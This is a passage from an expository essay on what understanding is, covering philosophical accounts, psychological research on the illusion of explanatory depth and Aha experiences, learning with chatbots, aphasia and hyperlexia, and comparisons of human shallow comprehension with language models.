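A sleeping person will use what they know when they wake up and someone asks, but this pupil has just had the chance to use the rule and didn't. Wilkenfeld can deny that the pupil understands because he requires a process for using the representation as well as the representation itself. Bengson requires the structure to be ready for use in guiding action or answering questions.

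Kelp's view has more trouble here. He says a person understands something if they know enough about it that, given the necessary skills, they would probably succeed at the relevant tasks. This is sensible for a paralysed physicist, who needs only a way to communicate. But the third pupil would also succeed if given the missing skill, which is using the rule. Kelp could answer that the pupil's knowledge is too poorly connected, since the pupil hasn't linked the rule to columns of actual numbers.

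It seems that the structure has to control what the person does. This brings the structure account close to the ability account, because a structure that controls performance gives the person an ability. The two accounts still differ on whether it matters which structure controls the performance, as in the case of Block's machine.

### Being told the reason

People can also know an explanation because someone told them, and still not understand. In an example from the philosopher Duncan Pritchard, which Hannon retells, a house burns down and a parent tells their young son that faulty wiring caused the fire. The boy now seems to know why the house burned down, but Pritchard says he doesn't understand why, because he has no idea how faulty wiring could start a fire. Adults are often in the same position. Grimm imagines that the gauges in his old Volkswagen go dead and a mechanic blames the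 ignition switch. Grimm has good reason to believe the mechanic but can't see how a switch could have this effect.

Defenders of the knowledge view can reply that the boy knows too little. *Is Understanding Reducible?* compares someone who only hears about the wiring with an electrician who works out the cause. The electrician also knows how wires can be faulty and why houses burn, and this extra knowledge could account for the difference in understanding. For example, it would let the electrician say whether the house would have burned with the power off, which the boy probably could not do.

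The boy may still understand a little. Wilkenfeld's six-year-old daughter knows that he came home late because a meeting ran long. He thinks she has some understanding of why, but that his wife, who has sat through such meetings, has more. This seems a better description than saying the girl has none.

Grimm raises a problem for the idea that more facts would always help. A student can accept on a teacher's word that a proof works and that each step leads to the next, and still not see why the theorem is true, even though the teacher has left nothing out. Kelp's requirement that knowledge be connected offers an answer. The student believes every step because the teacher said so, whereas someone who understands the proof believes each step because of the ones before it. Grimm also thinks that some beliefs include grasping. A person who sees for themselves that 2 + 2 = 4 knows it differently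 from someone who takes it on authority.

It is less clear that every part of the structure has to be knowledge. *Is Understanding Reducible?* rejects this view but finds the general approach attractive. A historian's understanding of why the Roman Empire collapsed draws on a huge number of beliefs and assumptions, some from inference and some from sources of varying reliability. She can hardly know that all of them are true, yet many of the uncertain ones presumably add to her understanding.

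But where beliefs come from may still matter. Kelp imagines a biologist who develops a theory through careful research, and the founder of a sect who, by coincidence, makes up exactly the same theory because it suits the sect. Kelp says that the biologist understands the phenomenon better, because the founder's beliefs have no connection with it. Someone who thinks understanding depends only on internal structure would have to say that both understand it equally well. Both could answer the same questions today, although the biologist would probably be better at correcting the theory if new evidence went against it.

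### Whether understanding must be true

The founder's theory happens to be true, but scientists often use theories that they know to be false. Physics teachers, for example, ask students to imagine a block sliding down a plane without friction. On a slope of 30 degrees, the block's acceleration is

g × sin 30° = 9.8 × 0.5 = 4.9 metres per second squared

No real slope is frictionless. With modest friction (a coefficient of 0.1), the acceleration would be about 4.1. A formula for falling stones that ignores air resistance is similarly false. The frictionless plane still helps students see that the steepness of the slope matters and the weight of the block does not. The philosopher Catherine Elgin calls such models "felicitous falsehoods" and argues that scientists often need them to understand things. If she is right, it seems understanding can't just be knowledge, since nobody can know something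 false.

Hannon replies that a false model can be a route to understanding without being part of what the person understands. A physicist who uses the frictionless plane knows that the slope has friction but believes it is small enough to ignore for the purpose at hand, which may well be true. A student who took the model literally would expect the block to slide down a slope of 5 degrees, where the friction the physicist ignored would hold it still. The student would have the same equation as the physicist but understand slopes less well.

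This reply doesn't help with people who believe the falsehood. Elgin mentions a child who thinks humans descended from apes, when humans and modern apes share an ancestor. Copernicus thought the earth goes round the sun in a circle, but its path is an ellipse. Both seem to understand something. Jonathan Kvanvig allows some false beliefs as long as they are not central to the subject, but the shape of the earth's path was fairly central to Copernicus's astronomy.

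It may be enough to credit people with the parts they have right. The child knows that humans and apes are related, and Copernicus knew that the earth goes round the sun. In *Muddy understanding* (2017), Wilkenfeld argues that understanding can be good in two separate ways, through accuracy and through usable ability. Copernicus's advance was mainly in accuracy, since astronomers who put the earth at the centre could predict where Mars would appear about as well as he could. But he could correctly explain that Mars sometimes seems to move backwards because the earth is overtaking it, even though he was wrong to describe the planets' orbits using circles.

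## How well the feeling of understanding predicts performance

People usually judge their own understanding by how it feels. A student stops revising once the chapter makes sense, and a patient signs a consent form because the doctor's explanation seemed clear. Psychologists can check such judgements by asking people to rate how well they understand something, testing them on it, and comparing the ratings with the scores.

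### Calibration

Calibration is how closely a person's confidence matches how often they are right. Suppose Ava answers 50 questions about a book and is 80% sure of each answer. If she gets 40 right, she is perfectly calibrated. If she gets only 30 right (60%), she is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

Ben also gets 30 right and is also 80% sure on average, but he is 95% sure of 25 answers and 65% sure of the other 25. He gets 22 right among the answers he is surer of and 8 right among the rest. He is as overconfident as Ava, but if he looks up the 25 answers he is less sure of, he will find 17 of his 20 mistakes. Ava is equally sure of every answer, so her confidence can't help her choose which ones to check.

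Researchers therefore have to check not only whether people overrate their understanding, but also whether they feel surer about the things they understand better.

### Ease and familiarity

People judge how well they understand a subject from cues, rather than by reviewing everything they know about it. One of the main cues is processing fluency, which is how easily they take in what they hear or read. A chapter is easier to read the second time, and its sentences feel familiar. The reader may take this familiarity as a sign that they understood the argument, although recognising a sentence is much easier than explaining it.

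A speaker's manner can have a similar effect. In a 2013 experiment, Shana Carpenter and colleagues showed students a short video about why calico cats are almost always female. In one version, the lecturer stood upright, looked at the camera and spoke fluently. In the other, the same lecturer hunched over notes and read the same words haltingly. Students who saw the fluent version expected to remember much more than those who saw the halting one, but they did not remember significantly more when tested.

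However, fluency is often a reasonable guide to memory. Gaviria and Corredor (2024), in *Understanding, fast and shallow*, note that when people find material hard to process, they typically study it longer, expect to remember less of it, and do remember less. Wiley and Miller (2026), in *Aha! Ratings as Metacognitive Judgments*, add that people judge their comprehension much less accurately than their memory. To predict whether they will remember a pair of words, people can try to recall it, which is much like taking the test. They have no such quick check for whether they have understood a chapter on inflation, so they tend to judge by how easy it was to read.

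### Explaining how a zip works

In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published a series of experiments on how well people think they can explain everyday things. The basic procedure had five steps:

1. Participants learned to rate their understanding from 1 to 7, using sample explanations of a crossbow that showed what shallow, middling and deep understanding looked like.
2. They rated how well they understood 48 things, such as a zip and a can opener.
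3. They wrote a step-by-step explanation of how four of these worked, and then rated their understanding again.
4. They answered a question that required them to know the mechanism, and rated themselves again. For a helicopter, such a question might be how it changes from hovering to flying forwards.
5. They read an expert's explanation and rated once more how well they had understood the thing at the start.

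According to Ylikoski, the ratings dropped sharply at each step, and the participants' own ignorance often shocked them. Gaviria and Corredor cite an effect size of 0.49 for two of the experiments, a drop of about half a standard deviation. After a drop of this size, a person whose first rating was average would be above only about 31% of the first ratings.

Rozenblit and Keil used the term "illusion of explanatory depth" for people's tendency to think they can explain how things work in more detail than they can. Most people can say that the slider of a zip joins two rows of teeth, but far fewer can explain that it brings the rows together at an angle, so that each tooth slots between two on the other side, or that a wedge inside the slider forces the rows apart on the way down.

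People were much better at judging how well they knew film plots, facts such as national capitals, and procedures such as cooking pasta. *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing* (Silk-Eglit and Kurtz, 2011) describes the illusion as absent for procedures and much smaller for facts and stories. If the participants had simply been boastful, they should have overrated their knowledge of capitals as well as zips.

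Rozenblit and Keil suggested four reasons why explanations are different:

- **People can see how many devices work while they are looking at them.** Someone watching a bicycle can follow the chain from the pedals to the back wheel, and may later overestimate how much of this they carry in their head.
- **Devices have parts within parts.** A driver who learns that the brakes stop the car gets a small rush of insight, and may wrongly assume that they also understand the brake lines and pads.
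- **Explanations have no obvious end.** A person who names the capital of Peru knows when they have finished, but it is hard to say when an explanation of a lock is complete, so people can't easily test themselves.
- **People rarely give explanations.** They have few past failures to learn from.

Other psychologists have added social causes. In *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, Wilson describes experiments in which people read about made-up phenomena. They thought they understood a phenomenon better if they were told that scientists understood it and that the explanation was easy to access. Gaviria and Corredor had earlier found that people overrate their understanding more when they think they ought to know the subject. But when the two researchers tested 255 Colombian students on their country's history in 2024, this expectation had no direct effect. Making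 the students remember patterns and syllables while they rated themselves had no direct effect either, although students who did worse on these memory tasks overrated their understanding more.

Part of the illusion may also come from how participants interpret the question. As *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out, someone trying to connect a phone to a speaker who asks "How does this work?" wants instructions, not an account of short-range radio waves. If participants take the rating question this way, a high first rating may be quite accurate, since they do know how to use a zip. Their rating would then fall because the experimenter had made clear that the question was about the mechanism. Rozenblit and Keil's crossbow examples should have prevented some of this confusion, but perhaps not all of it.

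### Doubts that spread

The usual explanation of the drop is that people notice gaps when they try to explain something. If so, failing to explain a zip should make them doubt their understanding of zips, but not of snow. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues tested this in three experiments with 831 people in all (*Broad effects of shallow understanding*, 2023). Participants rated their understanding of six things from 1 to 7, explained one of them, and then rated all six again. In the second and third experiments, some participants instead typed out a dull description of a bedroom between the two ratings. The six things were all devices in the first two experiments. The third also included snow, earthquakes, trade with China and immigration.

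The average ratings fell by these amounts:

| Experiment | The thing they explained | The other five things | All six, after only copying text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.54 | – |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.15 |

Explaining how one device works lowered people's ratings of their understanding of other devices at least as much as it lowered their rating for the device they explained. Meyers and colleagues warn against concluding that the effect on the other devices is larger, because the pattern varied from one device to the next. But the effect clearly extends beyond the device people explained.

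The people who only copied text also lowered their ratings, by about half as much in the second experiment as the people who explained. So explaining accounts for only part of the drop. People may think harder when they rate something a second time, or their first ratings may be too high. Experiments without a comparison group like this probably overstate how much explaining lowers ratings.

Wilson criticises the design because participants gave all six second ratings on the same page, so they may have compared the things with each other instead of considering each one by itself. But Wilson got a similar result when people explained six devices and rated twelve. Their ratings fell even more for the devices they hadn't explained, and the quality of their explanations made no detectable difference. In a second experiment, the illusion was still at least partly there a week later, even for devices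 people had already explained.

Another possible explanation is regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low scores to be closer to average the next time. Wilson mentions that nobody had tested this directly. Regression to the mean can explain why someone who gave a 7 later gives a 5, but it also means that someone who gave a 1 should later give a 2 or a 3. The average would stay about the same, whereas in these experiments it fell.

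These results make a lower rating harder to interpret. A person who fails to explain a zip and then lowers their rating for snow may have become more modest in general. They have not found a gap in their knowledge of snow, and a meteorologist might lower theirs too. General modesty would lower Ava's confidence from 80% towards 60%, which would improve her calibration, but she still wouldn't know which of her answers were wrong.

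People may not need to fail at explaining something to see that they understand it less well than they thought. *Reflecting on explanatory ability* (2016) reports nine experiments in which people briefly thought about how well they could explain something step by step before rating their understanding. This reduced overestimation almost as much as writing a full explanation did. It seems that people can often tell they lack an explanation once they consider whether they have one, but don't consider it unless prompted.

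### Comparing ratings with test scores

A fall in ratings shows that people have changed their minds, but researchers need a test to find out whether they were wrong in the first place. In the international survey *Explaining public understanding of the concepts of climate change, nutrition, poverty*, over 70% of participants said they could explain climate change, but only 41% could pick out the definition and explanation that scientists accept. The gap was smaller for healthy nutrition, which over 70% also said they could explain and at least 63% answered correctly. Each question had three options, so someone guessing had a one in three chance of being right. Picking an explanation from a list is also easier than giving one, so the share who could explain climate change was probably lower than 41%.

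*Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding* (2025) compares people's ratings of their understanding with their test results after they watched explanatory videos. The participants with the lowest scores overrated their understanding most, and those with the highest slightly underrated theirs. This common pattern can arise even when ratings contain no information about what people know, so it doesn't by itself show that the ignorant are especially bad at judging themselves, though people often take it to. For example, if everyone rates their understanding at 60%, a bottom quarter that scores 30% on the test will have overrated itself by 30 points, and a top quarter that scores 80% will have underrated itself by 20.

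In the same experiments, people seemed to judge their own understanding more accurately after working on demanding tasks about the video. Ylikoski wrote in 2009 that nobody knew whether people could learn to make their sense of understanding more reliable, and doubted it because readers struggle to judge their own comprehension accurately. The results suggest that people can improve, at least for material they have just worked on.

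*The Curse of Expertise* (2016) found that more educated people judged their understanding of familiar topics accurately but overrated their understanding of the subject they had studied at college. They failed to realise how much detail they had forgotten. For example, a former physics student may remember being able to explain the laws of thermodynamics and wrongly feel that they still can.

Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil (2026) argue in *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* that scientists, too, often think they understand a cause because their model predicts well. In their oldest example, from the 1690s, Isaac Newton had to work out which of three results was most likely: at least one six from six dice, at least two from twelve, or at least three from eighteen. He correctly calculated that it was the first, which has a chance of about 67%, compared with 62% for the second and 60% for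 the third. But his explanation in words of why it was the most likely would have given wrong answers to slightly different versions of the problem.

Shiffrin and colleagues also say that even researchers who are good at statistics overestimate how well they understand linear regression, the fitting of a straight line to data. This is their impression from long experience, and they give no figures. The Newton case shows that a great scientist can calculate correctly and explain badly, but it doesn't show how often a scientist's sense of understanding is wrong either.

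### Aha experiences

The evidence is more favourable for the Aha experience, the sudden, pleasant, confident feeling that a solution has arrived. In 2016 Carola Salvi and colleagues reported four experiments in which people solved short puzzles and said whether each answer had come to them suddenly or they had worked it out step by step. One kind of puzzle asked for a word that goes with "crab", "pine" and "sauce" (the answer is "apple"). On these word puzzles, 94% of the sudden answers were right, compared with 78% of those worked out step by step. On picture puzzles, the figures were 78% and 42%.

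The time limit may account for some of this difference. People had only about 15 seconds for each puzzle, so someone working step by step may have guessed from a partial answer as time ran out, whereas someone waiting for an insight had nothing to offer. Sudden answers were usually right, but the comparison doesn't show that an Aha experience is better evidence than careful reasoning with enough time.

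People also have Aha experiences about wrong answers, which psychologists call false insights. In 2017 Amory Danek and Jennifer Wiley showed 70 people videos of 37 magic tricks and asked how the magician had done them. Some wrong solutions came with an Aha experience, but usually a weaker one than right solutions did. People felt less pleased and less certain, and the solution seemed less sudden. Most of them had no outside way to tell whether they were right, so the difference suggests they had some sense of how good their solutions were.

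Wiley and Miller found the same in 2026 with different puzzles. They gave 377 students four puzzles, such as turning a triangle of ten coins upside down by moving only three of them. After each puzzle, the students rated from 1 to 5 how much their solution had felt like an Aha moment. Nobody told them whether they were right. On the triangle, correct solutions averaged 3.60 and wrong ones 2.25. The difference was smaller on two puzzles in which students had to correct a sum by moving a matchstick. Correct solutions averaged 3.24 and wrong ones 2.76 on one of these, and 2.52 and 2.11 on the other.

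Even when right answers are more likely than wrong ones to come with an Aha experience, most answers that come with one can still be wrong if the problem is hard enough. In Wiley and Miller's hardest puzzle, students had to move three matchsticks to make a fish face the other way, and only 17% of their solutions were right. If, to use invented figures, 60% of right solutions and 20% of wrong ones came with a strong Aha experience, 100 solutions would include about 10 right ones that felt like insights and about 17 wrong ones. In Salvi's word puzzles, most answers were right however people reached them, so the high reliability of the sudden ones is less surprising.

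Wiley and Miller asked students for the first move they thought of when solving a puzzle, and the students whose first move was right gave the highest ratings of their Aha experience. Psychologists had assumed that the Aha experience marks the moment when a person sees a problem in a new way. On that view, the highest ratings should have come from students who began with a wrong move and then found the solution, because they had probably had to rethink the puzzle. Wiley and Miller suggest that people judge whether they have had an Aha moment from several cues, including how quickly the solution came and how pleased they are with it. They admit that some students may have rethought the puzzle before they reported a first move.

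This view of the Aha experience as a judgement from cues also fits cases where people have the feeling without solving the problem, or solve it without the feeling. People sometimes report an Aha experience when someone just shows them the answer. In one earlier study, people who correctly solved classic insight puzzles reported an Aha experience only about half the time, so the absence of the feeling is not good evidence that someone has failed to understand.

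If people infer the feeling of understanding from cues, they should also be able to attach it to the wrong thing. In 2020 Ruben Laukkonen and colleagues asked 300 people to judge whether claims were true. In some claims, one word was an anagram that people had to unscramble, as they would if "lithium" appeared as "ithlium" in a sentence about metals. Solving an anagram shows what the claim says, but not whether it is true. Yet people rated claims, including false ones, as truer when they had solved the anagram, especially if they had an Aha experience while solving it.

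Laukkonen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 3,000 people in 2022, this time using broad beliefs about life, such as the belief that people's core qualities can't change. Again, the beliefs seemed truer to people who had just had an Aha experience over an anagram. In a further experiment, this happened only if the belief and the anagram appeared together. Someone who has a real insight while listening to a lecture might therefore become more convinced of whatever else the lecturer is saying at that moment.

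Outside a laboratory, the idea in a person's mind when an Aha experience arrives is usually what caused it, so the anagram results don't show that Aha experiences are usually misleading. This also means that people have little practice in noticing when something else caused the experience.

### Learning with a chatbot

Chatbots provide several of the cues that make people feel they understand. Their explanations are fluent, well organised and available on almost any subject. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) argues that this can give people a feeling of insight into their own problems, so that they don't check the chatbot's advice elsewhere.

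In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), 128 people looked at charts meant to show how an AI system had reached its decisions, with and without explanations by a language model. Most rated their understanding higher with the explanations. But the explanations could have raised the ratings by helping people understand the charts or merely by being easy to read, and we can't tell which from the ratings alone.

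*Irresponsible Counselors* cites an experiment by Chromik and colleagues in which people read supposedly understandable explanations of an AI system's decisions. The participants felt that they understood the system, but did badly when they had to predict its decisions in new cases.

In 2025 Hamsa Bastani and colleagues published an experiment in which nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey practised mathematics in class and then took an exam without help. Students who practised with a chatbot much like ChatGPT scored 48% higher in practice than students who had only their notes and textbook. The chatbot users then scored 17% lower in the exam, but did not think they had learned less. Other students used a version that gave hints written with teachers' help and avoided giving away the answers. They did about as well in the exam as the students without a chatbot, but thought they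 had done better.

The students seem to have judged their learning partly by how well the practice went. This is sensible in an ordinary lesson, where a student who solves more problems has usually learned more. Correct solutions are much weaker evidence of learning when the student has a chatbot, because the student may have copied them from it.

In a study published in 2026, Daniela Fernandes and colleagues asked 246 people to solve 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test with ChatGPT's help. They scored about three points higher than people who had taken the test without it, but overestimated their own scores by about four points. Those who knew more about AI were more confident and judged their scores less accurately. Because the score depends on both the person and the chatbot, overestimating it is not quite the same as overestimating one's own understanding. A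 person might understand every argument in the test and still wrongly trust the chatbot's answers to a few problems.

### What this means for the accounts of understanding

The experiments support Trout's distrust of the feeling. People who feel they could explain how a zip works often can't, and an anagram can make a false claim feel true. But the work on Aha experiences counts against his stronger suspicion that the feeling is of little use even as evidence. People had stronger Aha experiences about correct solutions than incorrect ones, even when nobody had told them which were correct.

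The experience account is consistent with these results, because Bourget doesn't identify grasping with an Aha experience or with confidence. Someone who rates their understanding of zips at 5 isn't reporting that they are picturing the teeth lock together, and they probably haven't pictured anything yet. This would explain why people often lower their rating after thinking briefly about how well they could explain zips. But it also means that people don't automatically notice when they lack the experience that grasping is supposed to be.

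On the ability account, we would expect people to misjudge their understanding until they try to use it, just as they misjudge how far they can swim. More surprisingly, trying to explain how a zip works changes how well people think they understand snow. They seem to treat their ability to explain one thing as evidence of their ability to explain others, which is reasonable if these abilities usually go together.

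On the structure account, the feeling of understanding is a person's guess about what is in their own head, based on cues such as speed and ease. Different structures can produce the same cues. A pupil who has memorised a million sums and one who has learned to carry may both answer quickly and feel equally comfortable with addition.

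## When speech and understanding come apart in people

People who can talk fluently and sensibly about something usually understand it. But brain damage and some developmental conditions can leave a person able to speak or read aloud far better than they understand. They can also leave someone unable to put a sentence together but still able to reason well. A listener therefore can't always judge how well a person understands from the way they talk.

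### Wernicke's aphasia

Aphasia is a loss of language after brain damage, most often a stroke. The clinical review *Language and language disorders* quotes a description of it as a breakdown in the "two-way translation process" between thoughts and language. In Wernicke's aphasia, which Carl Wernicke first described in 1874, people speak fluently but have trouble understanding and repeating speech. Wernicke's aphasia makes up 15% of aphasia cases soon after a stroke and 5% a year later, according to *Speech and Language Therapists' Views and Experiences of Working With People With Wernicke's Aphasia*.

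In severe cases the speech has a normal rhythm and mostly normal grammar but conveys very little. In an invented example, a patient answers a question about breakfast with "Yes, I had the tabber of it, and then they went over for the other one." *Unveiling aphasia* describes a patient whose fluent but incomprehensible speech led doctors to consider psychosis. Scans then showed that tissue had wasted away at the front of both temporal lobes.

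Milder cases are harder to spot. *Audiovisual integration of speech in a patient with Broca's Aphasia* also describes MK, a Danish speaker with Wernicke's aphasia. When asked to describe a picture, MK said things like "There is a tree. There is also a flagpole." He scored 48 out of 60 on a set of yes-or-no questions, where someone guessing would average 30. But he got "Is a dog larger than a horse?" and "Does July come before May?" wrong. He could follow "Point with the pen to the book" but not "Point to the book with the pen", because he always used the objects in the order he heard them.

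MK presumably still knew that horses are bigger than dogs. He seems to have understood the individual words and guessed how they fitted together, which works for many sentences. He therefore had trouble understanding sentences, not a lack of knowledge about animals or months. He also made mistakes when speaking, naming only 45 of 60 objects correctly and sometimes saying "spoon" for "fork".

Some people with Wernicke's aphasia don't notice that they are talking nonsense. *Metacognitive Treatment in Acquired Brain Injury and Its Applicability to Aphasia* summarises an explanation from the psychologist Willem Levelt and colleagues. They proposed that people check their own speech by understanding it, much as they understand other people's. On this view, people with damaged comprehension have lost the means of catching their own mistakes.

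This can't be the whole explanation. *Repeating with the right hemisphere* describes AFL, a 63-year-old woman whose speech was severe jargon and who understood very little. Yet she was fully aware of her symptoms and often cried in despair. She may have noticed that other people were confused, or sensed that her words were not the ones she wanted. In either case, she would have known that something was wrong without understanding what she had said.

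### Repeating and completing phrases

People with mixed transcortical aphasia say little of their own accord and understand little, but can repeat what they hear. The neurologist Kurt Goldstein thought that damage surrounding the brain's language areas had cut those areas off from the rest of the cortex. He called this "isolation of the speech area," as *Brain structural and functional correlates of the heterogenous progression of mixed transcortical aphasia* recounts. But his explanation doesn't fit every patient. *Preserved repetition in thalamic afasia* notes that some people could still repeat words even though the damage had reached the language areas.

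The best-known case is a young woman whom Norman Geschwind and colleagues described in 1968. Carbon monoxide had badly damaged her brain, and over about nine years she never produced a sentence of her own or showed any sign of understanding what others said. But she repeated what people said to her and often finished familiar phrases. If someone said "Roses are red", she would continue with "violets are blue, sugar is sweet". She also learned new songs by hearing them and could keep singing after the music stopped.

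The woman could finish a rhyme but could not tell a visitor whether she was cold. Her case is about as close as people come to only continuing a prompt. It shows that people can store sequences of words and continue them without understanding them, but not that anyone could hold a conversation this way.

### Reading aloud without comprehension

Children with hyperlexia develop an early and intense interest in written words and can read aloud far more than they understand. *Enhanced interest in letters and numbers in autistic children* reports that 6% to 20% of autistic children have hyperlexia, depending on how strictly researchers define it. About 84% of people with hyperlexia are autistic.

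*Meta-linguistic awareness skills in Chinese-speaking children with hyperlexia* describes a nine-year-old in Hong Kong who began to read at five without formal teaching. He read 140 of 150 Chinese characters correctly, better than about 95% of children in his grade, but scored 31 out of 65 on a test of understanding spoken sentences. That score is typical of a child of about five and a half, and fewer than one in a thousand children his age do as badly. *Visual recursion without recursive language?* describes a more extreme case, an autistic boy who began reading the captions on picture cards aloud at about two and a half. At eleven, he never combined more than two words except when echoing someone.

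When a hyperlexic child reads a page aloud fluently, the sentences make sense because of the person who wrote them, whether or not the child understands them. Similarly, the good answers given by the man in Searle's Chinese Room depend on whoever wrote the rulebook. To find out what the child understands, a listener has to take the page away and ask about it.

None of these people talks perfectly without understanding, so they are not the strongest possible counterexamples to the ability account. What people with Wernicke's aphasia say is often abnormal in content, people with mixed transcortical aphasia mostly repeat or complete other people's words, and hyperlexic children read what someone else wrote. Each of them has part of the ability to use language and lacks another part, and a few simple questions are usually enough to find out which part is missing.

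### Reasoning without sentences

The reverse case is easier to find. Varley, Klessinger and Romanowski (2005), in *Agrammatic but numerate*, studied arithmetic in three men with extensive damage to the left half of the brain, where most people's language areas are. The men could only guess whether a written sentence was grammatical. According to Mind Hacks' *maths ability without language skills* (2005), they could not understand even the words "seven minus two". Yet they could calculate with numerals, including in problems where the answer depends on the structure. For example, 5 × (6 + 2) is 40, but 5 × 6 + 2 is 32. A person who ignored the brackets, as MK ignored the grammar of an instruction, would get such problems wrong.

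Other studies have tested reasoning about causes and people. In 2000 Rosemary Varley and Michael Siegal described a man, SA, who had almost no grammar left but could still work out that someone who hadn't looked inside a container would be wrong about what was in it. The New York Times reported in 2024 on a task in which people with aphasia see that 321 follows 123 and work out that 654 should follow 456.

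*The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* (2021) tested two people with global aphasia, which affects both speaking and understanding. Neither could name any pictures aloud. In writing, one named 24 of 60 and the other named 2. They were also very poor at matching sentences to pictures. But when they looked at drawings of one person doing something to another and judged whether the event was plausible, they did nearly as well as healthy people of their age.

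*Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) brings together many such cases. People with severe aphasia have solved logical and mathematical problems, reasoned about causes, found their way around and worked out what other people believed. In brain scans of healthy people, the language areas respond strongly to sentences but not to arithmetic or other reasoning without words. Fedorenko and colleagues conclude that no form of thought tested so far requires language. Noam Chomsky and others reject their further claim that language is mainly for communication, but that dispute matters little here.

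Some psychologists think researchers have been studying the wrong patients. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia* argues that people in the best-known cases have lost grammar but kept many word meanings, and perhaps some inner speech. People who can't match single words to pictures, as in lasting Wernicke's aphasia, do much worse at reasoning. The two people with global aphasia fit this pattern, since both matched words to pictures well. In *Theory of mind deficits in non-fluent primary progressive aphasia*, 14 people with a disease that gradually destroys grammar watched silent videos about false beliefs. They judged the endings less accurately than healthy people, and those with worse grammar tended to make more mistakes.

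These results are weaker evidence than they may seem. A large stroke or a spreading disease can damage language and reasoning separately, so a group that does badly at both doesn't show that one depends on the other. One person who reasons well with almost no grammar is enough to show that an adult can reason this way without it. The objection is more convincing for word meanings, because nobody has found many people who have lost nearly all of them and still reason normally. The men in Varley's study had also learned arithmetic before their strokes, and one had been a professor of mathematics. As Mind Hacks notes, language may still be necessary for learning arithmetic.

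People can still understand why something happens when they understand few sentences about it. An examiner who judged them only by their speech, or by written questions, would badly underestimate them.

### Ordinary speakers on autopilot

Healthy adults can understand sentences but don't always do so. In his 2017 blog post "Better Babblers", the economist Robin Hanson argued that much human talk relies on "low order correlations", meaning knowledge of which words tend to go together and which combinations sound good. After eighteen years of marking student essays, he thought this was mostly what the median student learned. Such students do well until an exam question's correct answer differs from the one these associations suggest. For example, an economics student might associate rent caps with affordable homes and answer that a cap will help more people find a flat, although the supply-and-demand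 model they have just studied implies that landlords will offer fewer flats.

Hanson called this way of talking "babbling", and found it in polite conversation, TED talks and the remarks of public intellectuals about subjects they don't understand. He thought ignorant audiences often mistake babbling for deep understanding, though he did not think it was meaningless.

Sarah Constantin made a similar argument about readers in *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences* (2019), after OpenAI published samples of text by its language model GPT-2. The samples all looked normal when Constantin skimmed them, but turned out to be full of absurdities when read carefully. In one, scientists named some unicorns after their "distinctive horn", and the next sentence gave them four horns. In another, morning mist cleared and the day turned to dusk. Constantin noticed the mistakes in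 an interesting sample about Spanish history but not in an uninteresting one about video games. Some acquaintances found nothing wrong with the samples even when asked to look for flaws.

Constantin also described interviewing job applicants who all seemed bright, although most couldn't solve a simple maths problem. The few who could had not seemed brighter in conversation. Several readers replied that they could easily tell from a chat how clever someone was. Constantin conceded that they might be asking more probing questions. Another reader suggested that most people understand things deeply but informally, and don't bother in technical subjects because it takes too much work.

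Hanson and Constantin were describing their own experience, and neither measured how much talk or reading is shallow. Hanson's claim about students does fit the Berkeley students who misapplied ready-made rules about acceleration. The claim is harder to extend to polite conversation, because someone who says the weather is nice is using a stock phrase but would notice if it were raining.

### How many animals did Moses take?

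The evidence for shallow comprehension is better. In 1981 Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson asked people, "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?" Most answered "two", although they knew that Noah took the animals. The experimenters had told them to point out any question that contained a mistake, so they were not just being polite about an obvious slip.

People catch the mistake more often when the wrong name is less like the right one. Few would miss it if the question named Richard Nixon instead of Moses. In another example, from *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023), people are more likely to notice the mistake when a question calls the cartoon dog Snoopy a mouse than when it calls him a cat. The usual explanation is that people compare a word with what they remember and accept a partial match. Moses matches Noah closely enough because both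 are old men from the Bible with a story about water.

People can misread whole sentences in the same way without noticing. "No head injury is too trivial to be ignored" means that we can ignore any head injury, however trivial, just as "no car is too old to be repaired" means that we can repair any car, however old. Yet the sentence about head injuries sounds like sensible medical advice. *Can Language Models Be Tricked by Language Illusions?* (2023) mentions the suggestion that people make a reasonable guess at what the speaker meant, since speakers often make mistakes. This is usually a good policy, but it means that people can feel they have understood a sentence when they have understood a different, more likely one.

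People who fall for these illusions have the right knowledge but don't use it, so their mistakes don't show a lack of understanding. Anyone who says "two" can correct themselves at once if someone asks who built the ark. MK, by contrast, would probably have got the question about the dog and the horse wrong again if someone had repeated it.

### How far people resemble a language model

Early language models made some of the same mistakes. In *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022), one version of GPT-3 missed the error in 72% of questions like the one about Moses. One question asked which artist designed the Sagrada Família in Madrid. The church is in Barcelona, but a model that answers "Gaudí" has overlooked the error only if it has that information. Later models were very good at catching such errors, so learning to continue text does not inevitably lead a model to miss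 them.

In *Comparison of Large Language Model with Aphasia*, Watanabe, Inoue and colleagues (2025) compared four language models, including GPT-2 and a version of Llama, with people who have aphasia and with healthy people. They described the changing activity in a brain or a model as a ball rolling between valleys, and measured how evenly the ball divided its time and its movements among the valleys. By these measures, the models were closer to people with "receptive" aphasia than to healthy people.

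This is weak evidence that the models fail to understand in the way those people do. Only six people in the receptive group had Wernicke's aphasia. The other 46 had conduction aphasia, which mainly affects repetition. Many clinicians classify it as a fluent aphasia without comprehension problems. The researchers also fed the models random inputs and recorded their activity after they had answered. Watanabe and colleagues acknowledge that the models' false statements may have different causes from the patients' symptoms, and that speech in Wernicke's aphasia is less coherent than the models' text.

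Other researchers have deliberately damaged models to see how their language breaks down. In *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) compared a damaged model with 88 people with aphasia who had named 175 pictures. For six of eight kinds of response, including semantic errors such as "dog" for "cat", the pictures that produced it in people tended to produce it in the model too, with moderate correlations of 0.32 to 0.50. Two kinds of error that depend on speech sounds, such as "mat" for "cat", showed no such match. Yang and colleagues had predicted this because the model has no stage at which it assembles sounds. People and models may therefore make similar mistakes when choosing among words with related meanings.

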